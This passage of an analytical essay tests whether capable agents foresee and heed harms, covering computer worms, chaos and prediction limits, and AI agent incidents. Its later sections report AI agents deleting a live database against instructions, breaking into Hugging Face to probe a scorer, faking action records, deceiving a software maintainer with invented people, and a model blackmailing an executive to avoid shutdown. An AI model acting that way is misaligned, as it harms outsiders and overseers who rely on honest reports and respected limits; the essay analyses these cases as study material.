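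This matters for Pinker's argument because a rough model predicts the kind of harm well but the amount poorly. The amount of harm from a process that copies itself depends very sensitively on a rate that the author usually has to guess. A more knowledgeable agent would guess better, but it would still be guessing about a network it had never observed under those conditions. Foresight as defined here requires only recognising a serious risk, and Morris could have done that by treating his own estimate of the reinfection rate as unreliable.

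Better foresight would not have stopped the makers who accepted the harm, so NotPetya would still have happened even if the first three steps held for every author.

### Small harms, so far

However, no worm has come close to causing a civilization-scale catastrophe. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was roughly 0.01 percent of the world's economic output that year. Maersk, which handles close to a fifth of the world's container shipping, was largely working again within two weeks. After Slammer, Marcus Sachs, a White House official, told eWeek that there had been "no lasting damage done to the infrastructure". Even the largest of these worms affected far fewer computers than CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024, which could not copy itself.

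The damage a worm does is limited partly because each worm depends on a particular flaw, so it reaches only machines whose owners have not fixed that flaw. Programmers also respond quickly, and most victims can restore their data from backups. These limits would exist whatever the worm's author knew or intended.

But the worms did limited damage partly because their authors held back. The Morris, Slammer and Welchia worms destroyed no files, although small changes would have let the first two do so. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried destructive instructions, attacked a more widespread flaw or targeted a more popular service. Stuxnet's authors went to great trouble to spare everyone except their target. This supports Pinker, since it suggests that people capable of writing a worm usually have enough sense to avoid the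 worst version of it. But it also means that the mild record partly reflects what a few people wanted, so it is weaker evidence of how much harm an indifferent author could do.

Luck also helped Maersk recover from NotPetya. Its staff found only one surviving copy of the network's central directory, on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it. Without that copy, the recovery would have taken much longer.

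The sample is also badly skewed. A programmer who thinks of writing a worm, foresees the trouble and drops the idea leaves no record, so skilled programmers as a group look less prudent than they are. Some careless authors are missing too, because their worms failed to spread and nobody noticed. We therefore can't estimate from these seven famous cases how often a skilled author fails to foresee the harm, but they are enough to refute the stronger claim that skill of this kind guarantees foresight.

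*The internet worm*, an analysis of the Morris worm, cautions that the attack took place on an open network, so it shows little about closed networks used for critical work. That distinction was reasonable in 1988, but by 2003 Slammer had reached a nuclear plant's internal network, and Stuxnet later reached equipment that its owners had deliberately kept off the internet. A worm writer today can't assume that important systems are out of reach, but has far more history to learn from than Morris did.

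## Chaos, irreducibility and the limits of prediction

Robert Morris knew how his worm copied itself, and his main mistake was about how often copies would meet. In some systems, though, an agent could know every rule and rate and still be unable to predict what will happen. Step 2 of the argument, that the causal model an agent uses to cause vast harm also covers the side effects, might then fail even if that model is correct.

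### Small errors that grow

In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated weather on a computer with a model of only 12 variables, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*. He once restarted a simulation from a printout that gave the numbers to three decimal places instead of six. The new run followed the old one at first, but after a couple of simulated months the two had nothing in common.

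In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz proved that, roughly speaking, if a system follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into repeating itself, it is normal for two starting states that differ imperceptibly to develop into very different ones. Such systems are now called chaotic. Exactly the same start always leads to the same future, but nobody can measure the start exactly, so Lorenz concluded that an acceptable forecast of the precise state in the distant future may be impossible.

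Suppose a forecaster's starting error is δ₀ and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, so that after a time t the error is δ₀e^(λt). If she can tolerate an error of at most Δ, her forecast is useful until

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where T is the prediction horizon. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1°C and can tolerate 3.2°C has room for five doublings, so her horizon is ten days. If she measures the start a thousand times better, she gains ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement gains only another 20. To forecast a whole year ahead, she would need a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the error she can tolerate.

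The forecaster in this example has a perfect model and lacks only complete information about the present. So a rich causal model, which step 1 requires of a dangerous agent, does not by itself let the agent predict far ahead in a chaotic system. But many side effects can be predicted without such detail. A farmer can predict that his spray will kill bees without knowing where each bee will be that afternoon.

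### How long the weather stays predictable

Weather is the most studied chaotic system, and researchers still disagree about how far ahead it can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the usual two-week limit to a 1966 report that errors in an early global weather model doubled every five days.

The formula may overstate how far ahead we can predict, because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, an error about a gust of wind grows faster than an error about the position of a storm. Suppose halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on. Then no amount of improvement could extend the forecast by more than four days in total. Lorenz proposed a limit of this kind in 1969, and meteorologists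 often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for it.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from decades of past weather data instead of solving the equations of physics. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of these cases, which they calculated more precisely, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

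Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the later weather. The result shows only that good starting states exist, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could identify them in advance. The adjusted states might also work by cancelling out GraphCast's own errors. With the same states, the average error of Pangu-Weather, a different model, fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

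In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), the same researchers left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by about as much. The original gains therefore don't show how much forecasts would improve with better measurements. The researchers then adjusted the model and the starting state together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the changes corrected real errors in the starting state.

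Models like GraphCast may not even have the atmosphere's kind of chaos. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors do not grow rapidly in these models, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast events. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days. In a version that forecasts in one-hour steps, error growth was much closer to the butterfly effect, and forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

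They explain that a model trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small events without acquiring the errors those events introduce. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, models trained on every detail had forecast errors about seven times larger than models trained only on coarse records of the slow variables. They also trained models to run the weather backwards, which worked for 6.5 days, although errors in the real atmosphere should explode almost at once in that direction. GraphCast's long horizon may therefore be partly due to its simulating a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

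Vonich and Hakim have a reasonable reply, since they compared their forecasts with a reconstruction of the real weather, not with GraphCast's own simulations. The starting states they adjusted also contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the longest stretch of weather the forecasts had to reproduce, which left little room to encode the answer in them. Still, the dispute is over whether the limit on weather prediction is two weeks or a month or more, while the rabbits and cane toads took years to do their damage.

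### Systems that nobody can hurry

Even an agent that knew exactly how a process started might have no quicker way to find its state after a million steps than to work through all million. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, and he suggests that they are the reason people find complex systems so hard to understand.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. A solid block of ones therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so we can work out without running the rule that a block of a million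 will vanish after 500,000 steps. Rule 110 has no such general shortcut. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so a shortcut for all its rows would be a shortcut for every calculation.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) showed in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* that irreducible systems can still have predictable features. They used coarse-graining, grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, keeping only some of the information about each block, and checking whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. This worked for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata.

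Their best example is rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours were 1, or if it was 0 and exactly one neighbour was 1. Three ones in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So if we divide the row into blocks of three, a block is solid after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid before, which is rule 128 again. If the longest starting run is 21 ones, no run of three or more can remain after ten steps, however disorderly the rest of the pattern becomes. Someone who feared only long runs would know that the danger had passed, even if they couldn't predict individual cells.

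The result is weaker than it first appears. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof, and its one simple coarse description is nearly useless, since it shows only that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. The search found coarse versions of 240 rules, but some are as complicated as the originals. It found none for the other 16, including rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld do not know whether a faster computer would have found one.

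An agent also cannot choose which questions have easy answers. *Prediction* (2010) points out that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure is still easy to predict, so nobody worries that all the air will rush into one corner. But knowing the pressure would not help a worker predict where a particular speck of dust will land.

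Irreducibility is also a problem for step 3, because an agent that consults its model needs the answer before it acts. An agent that can simulate events ten times as fast as they happen can examine a month in three days, but if its simulation runs slower than reality, the catastrophe will happen before the simulation reaches it. The agent may also need many runs if the starting conditions are uncertain. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand disaster at least once, it would have to simulate the month about 3,000 times. A coarse model that answers the right question directly would save nearly all that work.

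### Families and outbreaks

Societies may be hard to predict because of chaos, irreducibility or simply missing information. The Fragile Families Challenge measured the difficulty without settling the cause. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams worked with data on families in a long-running American study, covering each child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family was evicted. The organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. Even the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

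To predict school grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and 2,121 children to learn from. The best score was 0.19, where 0 means giving every child the average grade and 1 means perfect prediction. Because the score uses squared errors, the typical error was still about 90% as large as with no information about the child (√0.81 = 0.9). The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method, which suggests that a more advanced algorithm would not have done much better with the same data.

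To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey the teams could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. His grades were low because he took his online classes that term in the basement, where he often played video games.

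Irreducible error here means differences between children who look identical in the data, and is unrelated to Wolfram's irreducibility. Asking more questions would reduce this error, but it would also make learning from the data harder, because the children would differ in more ways. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes-or-no answer, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

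These limits apply much more to individual families than to large groups. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that about 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction and 21% a layoff. Nobody could reliably tell which families would be affected, but a city could sensibly prepare for about 60 evictions among 1,000 similar families. A model that predicted no evictions would be right for about 94% of families but miss every eviction.

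The best-known measurement of how predictable epidemics are comes from Scarpino and Petri's *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2019). They measured how regular the ups and downs were in more than 25 years of weekly case counts from US states for nine diseases, including measles, influenza and polio, without making forecasts. For example, three successive weekly counts can fall in six possible orders, such as low, middle, high. If all six orders are equally common, the predictability is 0, and if only one ever occurs, it is 1. If two occur equally often and the others never do, it is 1 − ln 2/ln 6, or about 0.61.

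For every disease, predictability fell as the time series of cases got longer, but most single outbreaks were short enough to be predictable. Scarpino and Petri attribute the decline partly to changes in how a disease spreads, so old records can become a poor guide to new outbreaks. Measles cases became less predictable after widespread vaccination began. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* found that predictability also falls when records include only some infections.

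This measure ignores size, so an outbreak of 100 cases and one of 100,000 could get the same score. An agent might therefore predict that cases will rise and then fall without knowing how many people will become ill, a total that depends heavily on the reproduction number. The vaccination result also suggests that side effects are especially hard to foresee, because an agent that intervenes in a system may change the patterns it used to predict the system's behavior.

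### Forecasting a path and recognising a risk

The argument requires foresight only in the sense of being aware of a risk. An agent is aware of a risk if it knows that a certain kind of harm could well follow from its action and how bad that harm would be. It doesn't have to forecast what will happen, where and when. A woman who burns garden rubbish on a windy day during a drought cannot predict where any ember will land, because the wind is chaotic, but she can know that one may land on her neighbour's roof.

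Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though its details are not. Climate science relies on a similar distinction. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, explain that a climate projection estimates how the statistics of the weather would change under different conditions, such as more greenhouse gas in the air, rather than predicting the weather on a particular day decades ahead. It can therefore be used to estimate P(heatwave | do(more carbon dioxide)) without predicting the date of any single heatwave.

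Chaos also produces large effects that an agent can ignore. Someone who opens a window today may change the date of a storm next year. But as far as anyone can tell, a storm is equally likely whether she opens the window or keeps it shut, so the risk of a storm gives her no reason to keep it shut. She should worry about harms that her action makes more likely, which are usually much easier to find because they do not depend on the exact position of every gust of air.

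A rough estimate of a risk is often enough. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the plan would do good, the agent should abandon the plan whenever the risk is above 0.1%, whether it is 1% or 30%. But if the harm would be a billion times the benefit, the threshold falls to one in a billion, and the theorems on world models allow a capable agent to know nothing about dangers that rare.

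An agent whose model is good enough to reveal a danger can also miss it by considering only the most likely or average outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain tomorrow and a 90% chance of none. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 10 mm, and the one with the smallest expected absolute error is no rain at all. Neither would lead anyone to prepare for a flood. Beucler and colleagues describe how AI weather models that produce one forecast smooth out extremes in this way, and explain that other models avoid the problem by generating many possible futures.

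Events with no precedent are harder to predict. Beucler and colleagues report that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that were not in their training data. They argue that AI climate models should represent causes such as greenhouse gases explicitly, so that users can vary each one separately, and that developers should test the models on conditions outside the historical record. A civilization-scale catastrophe would also have no close precedent in modern data. Past statistics might give an agent a good idea of ordinary accidents, but to recognise the risk of an unprecedented one, the agent would need some understanding of how it could happen.

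The most serious objection to relying on risk awareness is that almost any action might lead to something terrible, and an agent that took every such possibility seriously would never do anything. A warning is useful only if there is some reason to think the action makes the harm more likely. There was such a reason in the case of Thomas Austin's rabbits, because rabbits had already overrun other places. Because prediction is limited, Austin can be excused for not forecasting how fast they would spread, but not for overlooking the chance that they would.

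People who burned coal before anyone understood its effect on the climate have a better excuse, because they did not know the mechanism existed. This is a different problem from chaos, since more knowledge of the causes would have helped them but would not have helped anyone forecast the weather a year ahead. Chaos and irreducibility therefore do little to weaken step 2 as long as the agent knows the mechanism and tries to predict the kind of harm rather than its details.

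### How the limits affect a planner

The same limits make an intended catastrophe harder to bring about, since a planner often needs events to follow a particular path. For example, someone who wants a government to fall during an election needs the crisis to peak in the right week. If the plan depends on several such forecasts, the chance of error grows with each one. This difficulty gives some protection against even a very knowledgeable attacker.

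A planner who can watch events and adjust doesn't need to see so far ahead. If errors double every two days and he measures the situation every day, his errors grow by only about 41% between measurements. A sailor crosses an ocean this way, without a forecast for the whole voyage. But an attacker may not be able to observe his targets so often, and he cannot steer something that spreads by itself once he has released it. An agent that watches for side effects can also correct its course if the harm appears while the agent can still stop it.

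Unpredictability protects least against a planner who does not care about the details. Stuxnet's developers had to predict how particular machines in one plant would respond, whereas NotPetya's needed only to expect that many computers in Ukraine would stop working.

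## Whether AI agents use and heed what they know about consequences

A builder who bursts a water pipe while drilling into a kitchen wall may not have known the pipe was there. He may have fitted it himself last year and not thought about it while drilling. Or he may have remembered it but drilled anyway, guessing he would miss it, because he wanted to go home. A plan of the pipes would have helped only if he didn't know about the pipe, and a reminder only if he had forgotten it.

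These failures are ignorance, neglect and disregard. In ignorance, the agent lacks the knowledge, so step 1 or step 2 of the argument fails. In neglect, it has the knowledge but doesn't consult it, so step 3 fails. In disregard, it consults the knowledge and acts anyway, so step 4 fails. AI agents are good for studying neglect and disregard because the general models behind them were trained on so much text that ignorance is often an implausible explanation. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators can sometimes see what they considered.

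*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) comes close to measuring the three failures separately. Agents answered correctly more than 98% of the time when asked whether certain actions were dangerous. Their scores fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same kinds of danger in a record of an agent at work. When they did the work themselves, they avoided the dangerous action less than 26% of the time.

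If all three tests had covered the same 100 situations, the agents would have known about the danger in at least 98, recognised it in about 75 and avoided it in fewer than 26. In about 50, they could have pointed out the danger to someone else but would have gone ahead themselves. These figures don't show how often in those 50 the agents failed to consider the danger and how often they considered it but disregarded it, because asking an agent to look for a danger makes it use knowledge it might not have used otherwise. But when the researchers added a separate step that criticised each proposed action, the agents took about 55% fewer risky actions. A reminder does little for an agent that has already considered a danger and disregarded it, so in many cases the agents had probably failed to consider the danger.

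### The genie that knows but does not care

People who worry about AI have long compared it to a genie that grants wishes too literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until events match a description. The device has an emergency button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. A future in which a falling beam kills the user before he can reach the button therefore counts as a success.

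The device fails because it understands nothing. Like the fuzzer that produced a photo file, it only checks outcomes against a test. Pinker's argument works well against this kind of genie, because a machine that understood its user would know that he did not want a beam to fall on him.

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* argues that a very intelligent AI could come to understand exactly what its makers meant and still not act on it. Similarly, a lawyer may know precisely what the opposing client wants and use that knowledge to defeat him. The AI's understanding would be part of its model of the world, and would guide its actions only if its makers had built it to act on that understanding. They would have to do this early, while the system was still too simple to understand them, because by the time it did, it would already have goals and might see no reason to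 replace them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a mathematical reason for the same worry in a 2014 comment on Edge.org. He wrote that if a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, optimising that objective will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory spends f on filters, where f is between 0 and 10, makes a profit of 100 − f and releases 50 − 5f tonnes of waste. A manager who cares only about profit will set f to 0 and release 50 tonnes, even if he knows the formula for the waste.

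If he counts each tonne as a cost of w, he maximises

100 − f − w(50 − 5f)

which rises with f when w is above 0.2. He then buys all the filters and releases nothing, although he knows no more than before. A manager who sets w at 0.19 releases as much waste as one who does not care at all, so a little concern may change nothing. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask.

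The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made the best-developed reply in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI that people have told to make them happy, and it decides to put them all on a drug. Loosemore argues that such an AI would know that its instruction was an imperfect attempt to express a wish, and would know a great many facts that showed its plan to be absurd. To go ahead, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible despite the evidence against them. He argues that a system with that flaw would make equally bad mistakes about everything else, so it could never become clever enough to be dangerous. He expected capable systems to weigh huge numbers of weak constraints together, so that no single statement could overrule the rest. Pinker similarly replies that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

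Bensinger and Russell show that an agent can foresee a harm and cause it anyway, so step 4 does not follow from the first three steps. They don't show how often real systems would do this. Their argument also weakens step 3, though they don't discuss that step. An agent that doesn't care about bystanders has no reason to spend time predicting what will happen to them, so it may cause harm that it could easily have foreseen.

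Loosemore's reply is convincing about faults that show up in ordinary work. An AI nanny that misunderstood "happy" so badly would also misunderstand "bedtime", and nobody would keep it. But the reply holds only if people can see the fault. A rare fault can go unnoticed through many tests, and harm to bystanders does not count as a mistake if the tests score only whether the task is done.

Much as Loosemore expected, language models learn what people mean from vast numbers of weak associations, and they rarely misread a request as badly as the nanny in his example does. Whether they act on what they understand is a separate question, and a good deal of evidence about it has appeared since 2025.

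### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

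The agent had Lemkin's instruction, and any language model has learned that deleting a database destroys its records, so the deletion was not due to ignorance. It may have been due to neglect or disregard. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation after the event is not a record of what it considered beforehand. Such an explanation is no better as evidence than a person's excuse, and possibly worse, since a person at least remembers the act.

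The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. In Gupta's account, the agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it had succeeded. Each file it moved then overwrote the one before, and only the last survived. The agent did not know the folder was missing, but this ignorance came from neglect. It could have checked by listing the folders, and it surely knew that computer commands sometimes fail. Step 3 therefore requires an agent to consult its model and also to check any part of it that may be out of date.

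Newer models may be less destructive. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as ones that lose data, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to break into a particular program using one specified flaw, and was told it would fail if it used any other method. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

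METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

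The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they thought an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly, and they hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Their ability to break into a large company despite this mistake supports the earlier finding that an agent can do harm with a poor model of the world, although the harm here was nowhere near civilization scale.

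The agents' reasoning shows that they knew of a limit, thought about it and disregarded it, although an early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found that agents often wrote that what they or other agents were doing was unintended, and it found no agent that took the attack to be part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for joining: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

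Fortune also quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". That fits METR's findings. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classed 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group.

### Whether the agents foresaw harm to outsiders

An agent can know that an action is forbidden without foreseeing how it will affect people. METR searched the records for signs that agents knew their conduct was unintended, but those signs do not show whether the agents predicted harm to Hugging Face's staff or users.

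Some agents did foresee a harm and heed it, as step 4 requires. One noticed that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, decided that this would be seriously unethical and left them alone, though it continued with other parts of the attack. Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and one of them forbade it because that would mean manipulating a real person. METR judges that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

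The agents were far more careful about consequences for themselves and each other. One was planning an experiment on the scorer just before submitting its task, but dropped the idea after estimating that the result would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its task might be above 20%. Others calculated that their chances were already poor and gave up their runs so that the group could learn something. When one agent made a risky test and did not come back, others warned everyone within minutes not to repeat it.

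So these agents could consult a causal model, quantify a danger and act on the estimate. In METR's examples, they reason much less thoroughly about outsiders. They mostly ask whether an action is in scope or ethical, and seldom what it would do to anyone. One would expect this from the barley farmer, who learns everything that affects his crop and nothing about the bees. In this report's terms, the agents disregarded a rule and neglected most of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

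METR also found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none did. One reasoned that reporting the exposed passwords it had found was not its task.

By the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, the break-in itself was intended, because the agents used it as a means. The side effects were elsewhere:

- Days before the attack, earlier agents had sent so much traffic through a shared internal service that it stopped working. They were using the same service to exchange messages, and OpenAI's repairs erased what they had written. Like Morris, they damaged the thing they depended on.
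- According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents stored some of Hugging Face's private data in public places.
- Agents replaced a trusted file in a shared store with a version of their own, which OpenAI's other tests could have run by mistake. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.
- After the attack, agents created connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

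An agent with a general knowledge of computers could have predicted all of these. Neither METR's account nor OpenAI's shows whether any agent did, so the cause could be ignorance, neglect or disregard, though ignorance is the least likely.

The agents' recorded reasoning has limits as evidence. The records were so long that METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. METR noticed that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR's account may be too charitable. The agents do seem to have been candid in their reasoning. About 7% faked part of the record of their actions, in small tests of a way to fool the scorer, but METR saw no sign that they were interested in altering their reasoning. A thought missing from the reasoning may still have influenced an agent, and OpenAI's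 overview of Astra calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading what they write.

The incident also bears on Loosemore's claim that nobody would build such a system, or that it would not work. OpenAI built one, and it worked well enough to break into another company. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the conduct as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

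OpenAI shut the model down, which Loosemore could say is the selection he had in mind, but it did so only after the harm, and the signs had been visible for weeks. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and to agents exchanging messages, and the team on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Tests that reached real people

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that harmful software published by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The models may not have known the targets were real, believing that everything within reach was part of the exercise, or they may have noticed signs that the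 targets were real and disregarded them. Telling which happened would require the models' reasoning from each run.

A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

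In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

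The agent knew much more than a literal-minded genie would. To deceive the maintainer, it had to predict what would make him suspicious and know that he would refuse if he understood the code. The deception was a means to its goal, so the agent could not have overlooked it. The side effect would have been the damage to everyone who later installed the software, and AISI's summary doesn't cover what the agent thought about them.

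AISI cannot say when the agent realised that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional exercise, and calls the evidence mixed. The agent may have thought the maintainer was a character in a game, in which case it did not know it was deceiving a real person, and its tricks were no worse than bluffing at cards. But if it knew he was real, it showed disregard for him.

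An experiment suggests that models behave differently when they believe a situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. It may have blackmailed less often when it believed the victim was fictional simply because it thought someone was watching.

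AISI's setup contributed too. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI's account of the third-party tests, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. A careful person would not need a rule against inventing false identities to trick strangers. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training, which is supposed to teach them good conduct, would need one.

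In September AISI reported on a test with simulated targets. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with the hacking filters switched off carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack involved tampering with software that other people rely on, which the agent in the August report had also attempted.

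OpenAI's own results ranked the two models the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI reported Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be right, because they come from different tests. An agent may respect a limit in one setting, perhaps one that resembles its training, and cross a similar limit in another. OpenAI's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

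### Classifying the cases

| Case | Failure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Neglect or disregard | Whether the agent considered the instruction before it deleted the data |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Neglect, then ignorance | Little, if Gupta's account is right |
| Hugging Face, the break-in | Disregard of a known limit | How many agents predicted harm to people |
| Hugging Face, the side effects | Probably neglect | Whether any agent considered them |
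| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Cannot be classified | Whether the models knew that the targets were real |
| AISI, August 2026 | Disregard if the agent knew that the people were real, otherwise ignorance | What the agent believed, and when |
| AISI, September 2026 | Disregard of a limit on scope | Whether the agent recognised the simulation |

Most of these cases come from hacking tests with safeguards turned off, and several of the tasks were impossible, so the rates are weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use. Like the famous worms, these cases were also selected because something went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody has counted how often agents in similar situations foresaw a harm and avoided it.

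Ignorance explains little here. When agents were ignorant, they were wrong about the particular situation, such as whether a folder existed or a person was real, and seldom about how the world works. This supports step 2, at least for general models and familiar kinds of harm, but it weakens the argument as a whole, which depends on agents using what they know.

### Incoherence or a wrong goal

An agent that knows about a danger and causes it anyway may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be inconsistent and pursue no goal steadily. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a way to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times. The part of its error that is the same every time is called bias, and the part that varies from one attempt to the next is called variance:

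error = bias² + variance

The incoherence of its errors is the share of the total that comes from variance.

Suppose two models each choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, A, 40% of the time. When wrong, one model always picks B, and the other is equally likely to pick B, C or D. Using squared error, both have a total error of 1.2. Variance accounts for 0.48 of the 1.2 for the first model and 0.72 for the second, so their incoherence is 40% and 60%. The first model seems to have a definite false belief, and the second seems to be guessing.

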